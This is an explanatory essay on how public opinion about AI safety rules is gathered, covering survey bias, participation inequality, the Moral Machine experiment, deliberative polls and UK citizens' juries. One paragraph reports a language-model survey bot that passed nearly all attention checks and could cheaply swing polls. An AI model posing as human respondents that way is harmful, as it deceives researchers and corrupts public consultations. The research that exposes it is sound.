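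In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The official figure fell within the small Axios–Ipsos survey's margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. Both large surveys invited people at random, one from Facebook's active users and the other from households with a known phone number or email address, and their errors came from who was on those lists and who replied. A website open to anyone gives its organisers less control over who answers than either survey had.

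Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Of three further small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined, two also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) checked German surveys against official vaccination records. Of 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59, 29 were off by more than chance could explain. Surveys that drew a random sample and let people reply in more than one way, such as on paper or online, were off by about 4 points on average in this age group. Web surveys without random sampling varied most. Some were very accurate, but nobody could have known in advance which ones. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 per cent in the Facebook survey and 14 per cent in a designed survey about a tenth of its size.

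The designers of the American Facebook survey disputed the criticism when it first appeared as a preprint. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that their survey overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to detect sudden local changes in symptoms. A bias that is constant across weeks and places cancels out in comparisons. They also tested how well the survey ranked states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021, one of its worst dates, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well, and by the summer 15,000 to 20,000.

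Bradley and colleagues answer that the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. But they too find that its ranking of the states had become fairly good by May. Both sides can be right, because a survey can put the states in roughly the correct order while overstating vaccination in all of them. A large open questionnaire might likewise show that people worry more about medical chatbots than about delivery robots, provided that self-selection distorts both answers similarly. It could not show what percentage of the public accepts a particular limit on risk.

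### A few people do most of the talking

An average at least counts each person once, but when people can comment, sign petitions or submit proposals as often as they like, a few may make most of the contributions.

The best-known description of this pattern is Nielsen's *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* (2006). He wrote that in online communities about 90 per cent of users only read, 9 per cent contribute occasionally, and 1 per cent account for most contributions. He credited the first thorough study of such inequality to Will Hill, who was at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. Nielsen said participation "more or less" followed the rule, and later measurements support the general pattern better than the exact numbers.

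*Power users in online democracy* (Bright, Bermudez and colleagues, 2019) analysed almost 850,000 French users of the petition website lapetition.be from 2006 to 2015. About 78 per cent had signed only one petition, and the other 22 per cent supplied just over 60 per cent of all signatures. The paper also cites research on the petition site Change.org, where 5 per cent of users made half of the signatures. The top 1 per cent there must have made less than half, so the rule overstates how concentrated signing is.

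Researchers often summarise such inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and 1 if one person contributes everything. The result depends heavily on whether users who contribute nothing are counted. If a site follows the 90-9-1 rule and its top 1 per cent produce nine-tenths of the content, its Gini coefficient is 0.98 across all users but 0.80 among contributors. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports 0.68 among users of the social network X who write Community Notes, which add context to posts. That is very unequal, but less so than the 0.80 in the example.

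Participation is more equal still in organised discussions, especially when people meet in person. In a trial of several deliberation methods, *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) measured how much each participant contributed. The inequality coefficient was 0.345 in face-to-face groups and 0.467 among people who posted in online groups. It was much higher in an optional online forum once the researchers included people who never posted.

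*Disproportionate Voices (2025)* examined 260 million comments by 6.2 million users on South Korean news, an average of about 42 each. Most of the inequality in participation came from a small group who commented extremely often, rather than from the many who commented rarely. This makes the inequality easier to correct, since organisers need to limit only a few people's comments.

Frequent contributors to petition sites don't want the same things as everyone else, which makes their influence matter more. Bright and colleagues found that heavy users' interests differed substantially from those of ordinary users, and that heavy users' own petitions were more successful. People were more likely to become heavy users if they had more free time or if their first experiences on the site went well. On the German parliament's petition platform, Puschmann, Bastos and Schmidt (2017), in *Birds of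 a feather petition together?*, found that people who signed one petition favoured different policy areas from people who signed many. Some users signed hundreds within weeks. According to the conference notes in ICTlogy's *The political click*, about 415,000 of the platform's users were concerned with a single issue, while only 504 belonged to the two most intensive groups. Organisers can therefore get a different list of public concerns if they count signatures rather than signers.

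Participation is also unequal between social groups. An earlier survey of 350 online petitioners, *Broadening participation through E-petitions?* (2011), found that Puschmann and colleagues' platform attracted mostly men who were already politically active, although they were younger than people who petitioned on paper. The GovLab, a research centre, found that women outnumbered men among registered users of Decide Madrid, the city's participation website, but men were overrepresented among active participants in every section. Unequal participation does not always lead to equally unequal results. Women start fewer petitions than men on Change.org, but the World Bank reports that theirs are more likely to succeed.

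### Invented people and machine-written answers

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on a plan to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million. An investigation by the New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted about 8.5 million comments for repeal in the names of people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit about 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names.

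These campaigns mostly relied on copied text and simple automation. Language models make fakes harder to spot because they can make each one different. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of an automated survey respondent built on a language model. It kept a consistent personality and passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election, 10 to 52 of these responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The experiment did not measure how often people corrupt real surveys this way.

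Real people also use these tools. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34 per cent of participants recruited through an online research platform said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix their grammar is still giving their own view, but someone who pastes in the question and submits the reply is giving the chatbot's answer instead. This is a particular problem when the consultation is about what chatbots should be allowed to do.

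Meng's formula assumes truthful responses, so it leaves out the error that fake answers add. If a tenth of the answers are fake and all favour a rule that half of real participants support, measured support rises to 55 per cent, whether there are a thousand answers or a million.

### Remedies and their limits

Analysts usually correct for self-selection by weighting the answers. If men give 70 per cent of the answers but make up half the population, each man's answer counts as 0.71 and each woman's as 1.67. Like quotas, weighting cannot correct for differences that were not recorded. If only technology enthusiasts of both sexes answered, weighting would produce a balanced group of enthusiasts. Weights also increase the influence of any fake participant who claims to belong to an underrepresented group.

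Weighting helps but often leaves large errors. Von Glasenapp found that it generally improved the German estimates. The Facebook survey in the United States did not weight by education, and its weighted sample underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census survey did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and rural residence explain part of the remaining gap. Partial corrections are still worthwhile, because accuracy depends on the square of the correlation, ρ. Meng shows that reducing ρ by a fifth improves accuracy as much as enlarging a random sample by more than half.

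A better remedy is to control who receives the questions. Companies such as Ipsos recruit a standing group of respondents from randomly chosen postal addresses and give internet access and tablets to those who have none at home. Survey researchers call this a probability-based online panel, although its members do not deliberate. When Bradley and colleagues removed 21 respondents without their own internet connection from one Axios–Ipsos wave, its overestimate of vaccination grew by half a percentage point. When they instead weighted that wave only by age and sex, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with Facebook's 11. Most of its advantage therefore came from recruitment. However, such panels include too few people from rare groups to support many conclusions about them, some people still decline to join, and members can let a chatbot answer for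 them.

Identity checks stop invented people and duplicate accounts, but they cannot show who wrote an answer. They may also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants to report a danger at an AI company. Organisers can make this less likely by verifying people privately and letting them appear under a pseudonym. The German parliament's platform introduced pseudonyms in 2012. Most signers have used them since, largely because the form selects that option by default, and Puschmann and colleagues cite research that found no significant change in the number of signatures.

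Limiting how often each person can comment addresses participation inequality. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) list such limits among the features of platforms designed for deliberation, and argue that unlimited commenting lets a few voices dominate. The limits depend on identity checks, because a determined commenter can open a second account. They can also stop someone with a lot of useful information from sharing all of it. Organisers can avoid this by accepting every comment but counting how many different people raise each point. Neither approach brings in people who don't take part at all.

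### What open calls are good for

The case against open processes is strong when the result is a percentage, but much weaker when organisers are looking for hazards, because they don't need a representative sample to learn that something can go wrong. One person who reports that a delivery robot blocked their wheelchair on a narrow pavement has identified a problem, even if that person is highly unusual.

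Small panels are bad at this kind of search. If a minority makes up a share q of the population, the chance that a random group of 100 includes at least one of its members is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This is about 10 per cent for a minority of one in a thousand and about 1 per cent for one in ten thousand. Suppose an open call gets a million answers from a population of 100 million. A minority of one in ten thousand has 10,000 members. If they respond at the average rate of 1 per cent, 100 of them take part, and even at a tenth of that rate, ten do. A panel can invite witnesses from such groups, but its organisers first have to know that the groups are affected.

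Self-selection can even be an advantage here, because people who have had a bad experience with a system have more reason to write in. Fake submissions also do less damage. A false hazard report wastes time, but engineers can test whether the robot fails as described, whereas nobody can test a false statement of opinion. The fake net-neutrality comments would have mattered little to an official who was reading only for new arguments.

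However, sorting the reports takes a lot of work. Enríquez and colleagues note that agencies struggle to extract useful information from open comment periods, where much of the input is duplicated. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a hazard is, because a problem that annoys well-connected people may produce thousands of messages and a lethal one only a few. Engineers who need a probability for their specification have to measure it separately.

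A group that says nothing may still be at risk. If heavy users tend to have more free time, as on the French petition site, night-shift workers and carers may go unheard, even though they meet delivery robots at hours when few others do. People who cannot use the website at all may also go unheard. Organisers have to ask these groups directly.

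## What did the Moral Machine learn from 40 million answers?

The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that opened in June 2016, is the largest attempt to ask the public quick moral questions about AI. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that by December 2017 the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million visitors in 233 countries and territories, or about 17 decisions per visitor.

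### What a visitor saw

Every dilemma showed a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. In one dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against a red signal, or swerves and kills its own passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and there was no button for "no preference".

Each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The researchers varied nine factors: species (humans or pets), the number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether a group was inside the car or on the road, and whether the car had to swerve to save it. A session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of the first six factors, and one was entirely random.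 The other three factors varied at random in all 13. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

Afterwards the site showed visitors which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share this summary on social networks and answer optional questions about themselves.

### How the researchers measured each factor

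For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that participants spare a young group minus the probability that they spare an elderly group, averaged over the other features of the dilemmas.

Suppose, as an illustration, that dilemmas differ only in age and in whether the car must swerve to save the young group.

| Dilemma | Choose to save the young | Choose to save the elderly |
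|---|---|---|
| Staying on course saves the young | 80% | 20% |
| Swerving saves the young | 70% | 30% |
| Average | 75% | 25% |

The effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The effect of staying on course can be calculated from the same answers. Visitors choose to stay on course 80 per cent of the time in the first row and 30 per cent in the second. The average is 55 per cent, against 45 per cent for swerving, so the effect is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The two effects can be separated because both kinds of dilemma are equally common.

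An effect of 0.50 would result if every visitor saved the young three times out of four, or if half of them always saved the young and the other half ignored age. We therefore can't tell from the effect alone how many people hold the preference.

### What the visitors preferred

Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The effect of age was 0.49, so visitors saved the younger group in roughly three out of four such dilemmas. The characters they spared most were a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Criminals ranked below dogs but above cats. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Awad and colleagues, in the accepted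 manuscript of their paper, call both preferences too weak to be fully relevant to policy.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and favoured women and fit people especially strongly.

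Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors distinguished more between high-status and low-status characters. In richer countries with stronger legal institutions, visitors were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. A single worldwide rule about jaywalkers would therefore fit some countries' answers better than others'.

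### Who answered

About 586,000 of the self-selected visitors gave demographic information, and only 27 per cent of them were women. Most users were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

Awad and colleagues checked the effect of this imbalance for the United States by weighting the American visitors who had filled in the survey to match the population's gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, apart from the small effect for pedestrians versus passengers. None of six personal characteristics, including religion and political views, reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly.

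These checks make it unlikely that the surplus of young men produced the main ranking, at least in the United States. But they cannot show what people who would never visit such a website think, or correct the results for other countries. The researchers add that their sample is arguably close to the internet-connected people who will buy driverless cars first. That is a reasonable defence for predicting sales but a poor one for setting a safety requirement, which also has to protect pedestrians.

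The researchers also argue that the data are sound because countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to American ones. This suggests that the differences between countries are real, but as with the Facebook vaccination survey, it doesn't mean that the levels measured in each country are right.

The main worldwide results could have been found with far fewer than 40 million answers. The age effect was 0.49, with a standard error of 0.0008. With 10,000 answers, the standard error would have been roughly 0.05, which is still small compared with the effect. A representative sample of under a thousand people could provide 10,000 answers in one session each. The millions of additional answers were useful for comparing countries and covering unusual combinations of characters.

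### From answers to a decision rule

Three of the Moral Machine's researchers also worked on a way to make cars act on the answers. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) notes that nobody has a formal specification of correct ethical principles and proposes a simulated election instead. The car would use the election only when it could not technically avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter.

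They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters. For each voter, a program estimates a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is then:

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

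Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as x's lead grows. Suppose a voter gives a weight of 1.5 to each child saved and 1 to each adult. Saving two children scores 3 and saving two adults scores 2, so the model predicts that this voter will save the children with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

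A car in an emergency can't evaluate 1.3 million models in time, so the researchers average all the weights in advance, and the car picks the outcome with the highest average score. They prove that with a single averaged model like this, most common voting rules accept the same outcome, so nobody has to choose among those rules.

Averaging can still give a different result from the simulated vote it replaces. Suppose one voter's model puts outcome A ahead by 3 points, and two other voters' models each put B ahead by 1 point. On average, A leads by (3 − 1 − 1)/3, or a third of a point. But in the simulated vote A would get only about 44 per cent, because a 3-point lead cannot count for more than one vote. Large weights in this model reflect consistent answers rather than strong feelings, so the average favours people who answer by a simple rule.

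In practice, the averaged model rarely picks a different winner from the simulated vote. In 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This agreement shows that averaging is an accurate shortcut for the simulated vote, but not that the individual models represent their voters well. Each voter had made only about 14 comparisons. In a test with artificial voters whose true preferences were known, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter identified the right group decision 84.3 per cent of the time, rising to 92.4 per cent with 100 comparisons.

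Noothigattu and colleagues describe a later project that used the same approach with far fewer people. A Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees to compare possible destinations for a donation. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. These participants knew the subject, and each gave the researchers about seven times as much information as the average Moral Machine voter.

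### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how much influence a minority keeps under this averaging. They imagine a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average is a third arrow between them, closer to the majority's.

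If everyone answers honestly, the share of disputed cases that the minority wins equals the angle between the majority's arrow and the average arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. The table shows this share for a minority of 30 per cent.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in which they disagree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
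| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always gets less than its 30 per cent share, and it gets the least when it disagrees most with the majority. But a separate majority vote on each case would give this minority nothing. The result is a good argument against calling the average proportional, but a weaker one for replacing it with ordinary voting.

The minority fares even worse if people exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always report weights that offset the minority's and make the average exactly match the majority's true preference. Sometimes the reports never settle, because each group keeps changing its own in response to the other's, but whenever they do settle, the majority wins every disputed case. Members don't need to coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Moral Machine visitors had little reason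 to exaggerate because their answers wouldn't control any real car, but people consulted on a binding safety requirement would have a reason to.

The alternatives also have problems. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in this two-group model the result then matches the majority's preferences completely, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and applying their preferences to everybody gives nobody a reason to lie, and over many draws each group gets its way in proportion to its size. But few people would accept this method for decisions about who lives. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better formulas will not be enough, and that people with conflicting values also need ways to argue about them and reconcile them.

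### Did the forced choice create the inequality?

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray object that people appeared to want unequal treatment because the site made them choose between unequal outcomes. A visitor who believed a car should ignore age, gender and status had no way to say so.

The experiment's design is a partial defence against this criticism. Awad and colleagues note that visitors could follow simple rules, such as always letting the car go straight on. The computer decided at random which group this would save, so a visitor who followed that rule would save the young about half the time and add nothing to the age effect. Forced choice alone therefore cannot produce an effect of 0.49, and many visitors must have tended to save the young.

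But favouring the young in a forced choice is different from wanting cars to treat people differently by age. Someone who would have pressed an "equal treatment" button may use age to break the tie, and their click looks the same as that of someone who would support an age rule in law. The objection therefore holds against reading the results as support for a policy. Adding an "equal treatment" button would have been an easy way to tell these people apart.

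### Certain deaths and uncertain driving

In the dilemmas, the car can identify exactly who is in front of it and predict with certainty who will die. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Colin Klein object that real driving is not like this. Awad and colleagues concede that the assumption is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable.

This gap is serious for a safety specification, which deals mostly with probabilities. Suppose swerving carries a 1 per cent risk of killing a child and staying on course carries a 5 per cent risk of killing an adult. Engineers could multiply the averaged scores by these probabilities, but no visitor said whether they would weigh risks that way. The answers help even less with everyday choices, such as how fast to drive past a parked van that might hide a pedestrian.

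### Would the same people answer the same way tomorrow?

The Moral Machine did not directly test whether visitors would make the same choices on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this for a different decision, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions recurred, with the patients and their features in a different order.

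In the larger of two studies, people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time on uncontroversial choices, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on controversial ones. This wavering is noticeable, given that a person who tossed a coin would score little more than 50 per cent. Only 5 of 52 participants never changed an answer. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to be the reason. They wavered most when their own apparent priorities favoured the two patients almost equally.

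The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on about 74 per cent. Part of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since models fitted to a perfectly consistent artificial participant agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

The samples were small, with 19 and 52 people analysed, and the questions were about kidneys rather than cars. But Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their minds on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which are closer to the Moral Machine's.

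Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across many voters. They are probably right about the worldwide averages, because random wavering makes a preference look weaker but does not reverse it. The noise does more damage to a model built from one person's 14 answers. Averaging also helps least in close cases, which are the ones a decision rule has to settle. In one of the kidney questions, 53 per cent of answers favoured one patient, but individuals departed from their usual answer about 14 per cent of the time, so the result is a weak basis for calling either patient the public's choice.

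### When the public and an ethics commission disagree

In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules for such dilemmas. As Awad and colleagues report them, rule 7 puts human life before animal life, which matches the visitors' preference. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It also prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

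The researchers say that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy, and they do not conclude that Germany should change its rule. They also say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word even on what society prefers. But they say policymakers who give children no special status should expect to explain why, and to face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. In the accepted manuscript, the researchers also hope the experiment will encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

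This position is sensible, but it fits poorly with the voting system that some of the same researchers helped design, which uses the averaged answers to decide cases the law doesn't cover. Under the German rule, the law would cover age, so the car would have to ignore one of its voters' clearest preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should count at all, and call adding ethical and legal principles the most important next step.

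### Language models take the test

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on 10,000 newly generated Moral Machine dilemmas, though the slower reasoning models answered only the first 5,000. The researchers calculated the same nine effects for each model and measured their distance from the human ones. This distance is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. A smaller distance means closer agreement with the website's visitors.

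*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained models to follow particular kinds of preference, gave them the dilemmas, and compared their answers with the human ones. At first the models often refused to choose, which the website had not allowed its human visitors to do.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that a benchmark of this kind uses survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. For example, a model that followed the German rule on age would ignore age completely, so its age effect would be 0 instead of 0.49. Even if it matched people perfectly on the other eight factors, its distance from them would be 0.49, and the benchmark would count its compliance with the rule as an error. The distance measures how closely a model imitates the Moral Machine's visitors, but developers still have to decide whether they want that.

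### What a click leaves out

Quick questions work well for comparing a fixed set of options. If engineers had already decided that a delivery robot may either wait at a crossing or take a longer route, thousands of short answers could show which option people mind less, and whether that differs between cities.

The Moral Machine's designers chose which factors visitors could weigh. They included fitness and social status but left out race and ethnicity, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that such an omission is itself an ethical choice. However many people visited, they could not add or remove a factor, or propose that the car should have been going more slowly.

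Clicks also don't show why visitors chose as they did. A visitor might save a child because the child has more years to live, because children are less able to protect themselves, or because adults accept the risks of traffic. These reasons lead to different rules, so an engineer who knows only that people spare children cannot tell which rule to write. The first reason favours a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old, while the second favours a frail 80-year-old over both.

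Visitors also didn't say how much risk is too much. Their answers rank one death against another, so they can't be used to set the limit p on the probability of hitting a pedestrian, or to determine how much people would let traffic slow down to reduce that probability.

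## What do panel members learn, and would another panel conclude the same?

Moral Machine visitors needed no preparation and spent only moments on each dilemma. A panel takes days of each member's time, and the main justification is that members learn enough to judge a technical question. Their learning can't be judged by whether they change their minds, because someone can learn a lot and keep the same opinion, or switch sides because a confident neighbour did. Researchers measure learning by asking participants and a control group factual questions before and after the discussion.

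### America in One Room

One of the largest tests of this kind is America in One Room, a deliberative poll held over a weekend in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its standing, randomly recruited group of survey respondents. Of these, 523 completed the weekend. Another 844 people from the same source formed the control group.

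The briefing materials gave arguments for and against 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. An advisory committee and subject experts with opposing views checked the materials for balance. The organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, which stayed together from Thursday to Sunday. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

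*America in One Room*, the organisers' executive summary, reports the results of a seven-question knowledge test on topics such as the number of undocumented immigrants and the tax rate on capital gains. Participants' average score rose from 46 to 60 per cent, while the control group's rose by one point. The weekend therefore added about 13 points, or roughly one more correct answer out of seven. Participants still got 40 per cent of the answers wrong on subjects they had just discussed. This is weak support for the claim that panels master technical detail, although a panel that spends several weekends on one subject might do better than people who covered five in four days.

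### Opinions moved further than knowledge

Some opinions changed dramatically.

| Proposal | Group | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

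The control group's opinions hardly changed, so news events cannot explain these shifts. Facts alone probably can't either. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received the information but did not discuss it changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion seems to be necessary, but people may change their minds because they hear good arguments that are new to them, or because they drift towards what the rest of the group seems to think.

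We can't tell from the size of a shift which of these happened, but the reasons people give can help. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals mentioned the national debt. On the minimum wage, participants from different regions pointed out that a single national figure didn't reflect local differences. Someone answering a survey at home could easily overlook these relevant considerations.

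### What was left a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals that had most divided the parties into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the weekend, participants had moved a good part of the way back to their original positions, and no effect on their policy opinions remained when they were compared with the control group.

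But in October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. They also became better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. They had not improved at this by the end of the weekend but had ten months later, so they must have learned it on their own.

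The explanation covers only part of the gap. If nearly everyone supports one of the two candidates, a 24-point wider lead means about 12 points more support for Biden. In the researchers' analysis, opinion changes during the weekend account for about two points, or six among people who started slightly left of centre. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the rest. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, 463 participants and 710 members of the control group answered an election follow-up, and Fishkin and colleagues found that the two groups remained similar to each other in make-up. But participants had to be willing to spend a long weekend in Dallas, and they may have differed from the control group in ways that nobody measured.

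The researchers do not think fading opinions are a problem for public consultation. They argue that a government wants to know what people conclude while the arguments are fresh, and that people naturally forget the arguments later. That is reasonable for a single decision, but an AI safety requirement may stay in force for years, and developers should not assume that even the panel's own members would still vote for it.

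### The UK juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. This trade-off arises because some AI systems are very accurate but nobody can trace how they reach a decision, while simpler systems are easier to explain but may make more mistakes. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, and a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries.

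Each jury had 18 members, who received £500 each. They had answered advertisements, mostly on a job website, rather than being chosen by sortition. From 451 applicants, the organisers chose 36 who broadly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and views on automated decisions.

The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) lists what the jurors learned about. On the first two days, one expert explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another covered the law. Two more argued for opposite sides, one for accuracy and one for explanations. The jurors then considered four uses of AI and chose between three imaginary systems for each:

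- System A was 75 per cent accurate and gave a full explanation, so that people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B was 85 per cent accurate and gave a partial explanation, which showed which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was 95 per cent accurate and gave no explanation.

A fifth expert described the explanations that each system might give. In video interviews, people whose work related to the four uses discussed how much accuracy and explanations mattered. The jurors listed each system's advantages and disadvantages in small groups, then voted anonymously. The votes below combine both juries and come from *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021).

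| Use of AI | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, jurors thought that a correct decision could save a life and that patients had little use for an explanation. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where you only need to know that you have won. In recruitment, they cared less about accuracy because a job does not necessarily have one best candidate, and a rejected applicant can learn from an explanation. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to work on, and some doubted that any AI system could predict reoffending.

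Several comments showed a good grasp of the technology. One juror realised that data on past transplants would favour people who had been healthy enough to receive one. Another expected that if a system was almost always right, doctors would follow it even when it was wrong. But the researchers analysed votes, notes and discussions, not knowledge scores, so we can't tell how much the average juror learned.

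The figures the jurors worked with were also simplified. If only 5 in 100 patients examined for a stroke had one, a system that always answered "no stroke" would be 95 per cent accurate but would miss every stroke. To specify a safe system, engineers would need to know how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one missed stroke, but the organisers did not ask the jurors this.

### How the jurors compared with the wider public

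Before the juries met, the organisers asked applicants how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. Of the people selected, 64 per cent were not very or not at all comfortable, the same percentage as in a national survey of 2,074 adults, so the jurors started with typical views on this question. But van der Veer and colleagues had no matching national figures for the choice between the three systems, so they could not compare the final votes with public opinion.

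*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a separate survey project, gives a rough comparison. Researchers defined interpretability and accuracy for participants, checked that they understood both terms, and had them use a slider to trade one against the other for five uses of AI. Participants valued being able to understand a system but put accuracy first. The jurors may therefore have preferred accuracy in health care even without five days of discussion. The jury's reasons are more informative, because they explain why the preference weakens in recruitment and criminal justice.

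A more recent project produced a similar result for health care. In March and April 2026, the research company Ipsos held workshops for the Health Foundation, a British charity, with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* reports that participants put accuracy first and generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They also wanted humans to oversee it, especially in diagnosis. The jurors in 2019 could not trade accuracy or explanation for more oversight, because their three systems differed only in accuracy and explanation. This matters because a clinician may find it hard to oversee a system that gives no reasons.

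### Can organisers steer the result?

Organisers choose the question, the options and the experts, and each choice can influence the answer. The UK juries illustrate all three.

The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider the trade-off between accuracy and explanation artificial, but said it needed a clear choice to find out how much jurors valued explanations. In some cases, a simple system is as accurate as a complex one, so there is no trade-off. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* describes other British juries, whose main worry about AI in health care was that it would lack empathy. Empathy was not one of the differences between systems A, B and C. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, but if a regulator read only one, its priority would depend on which one it read.

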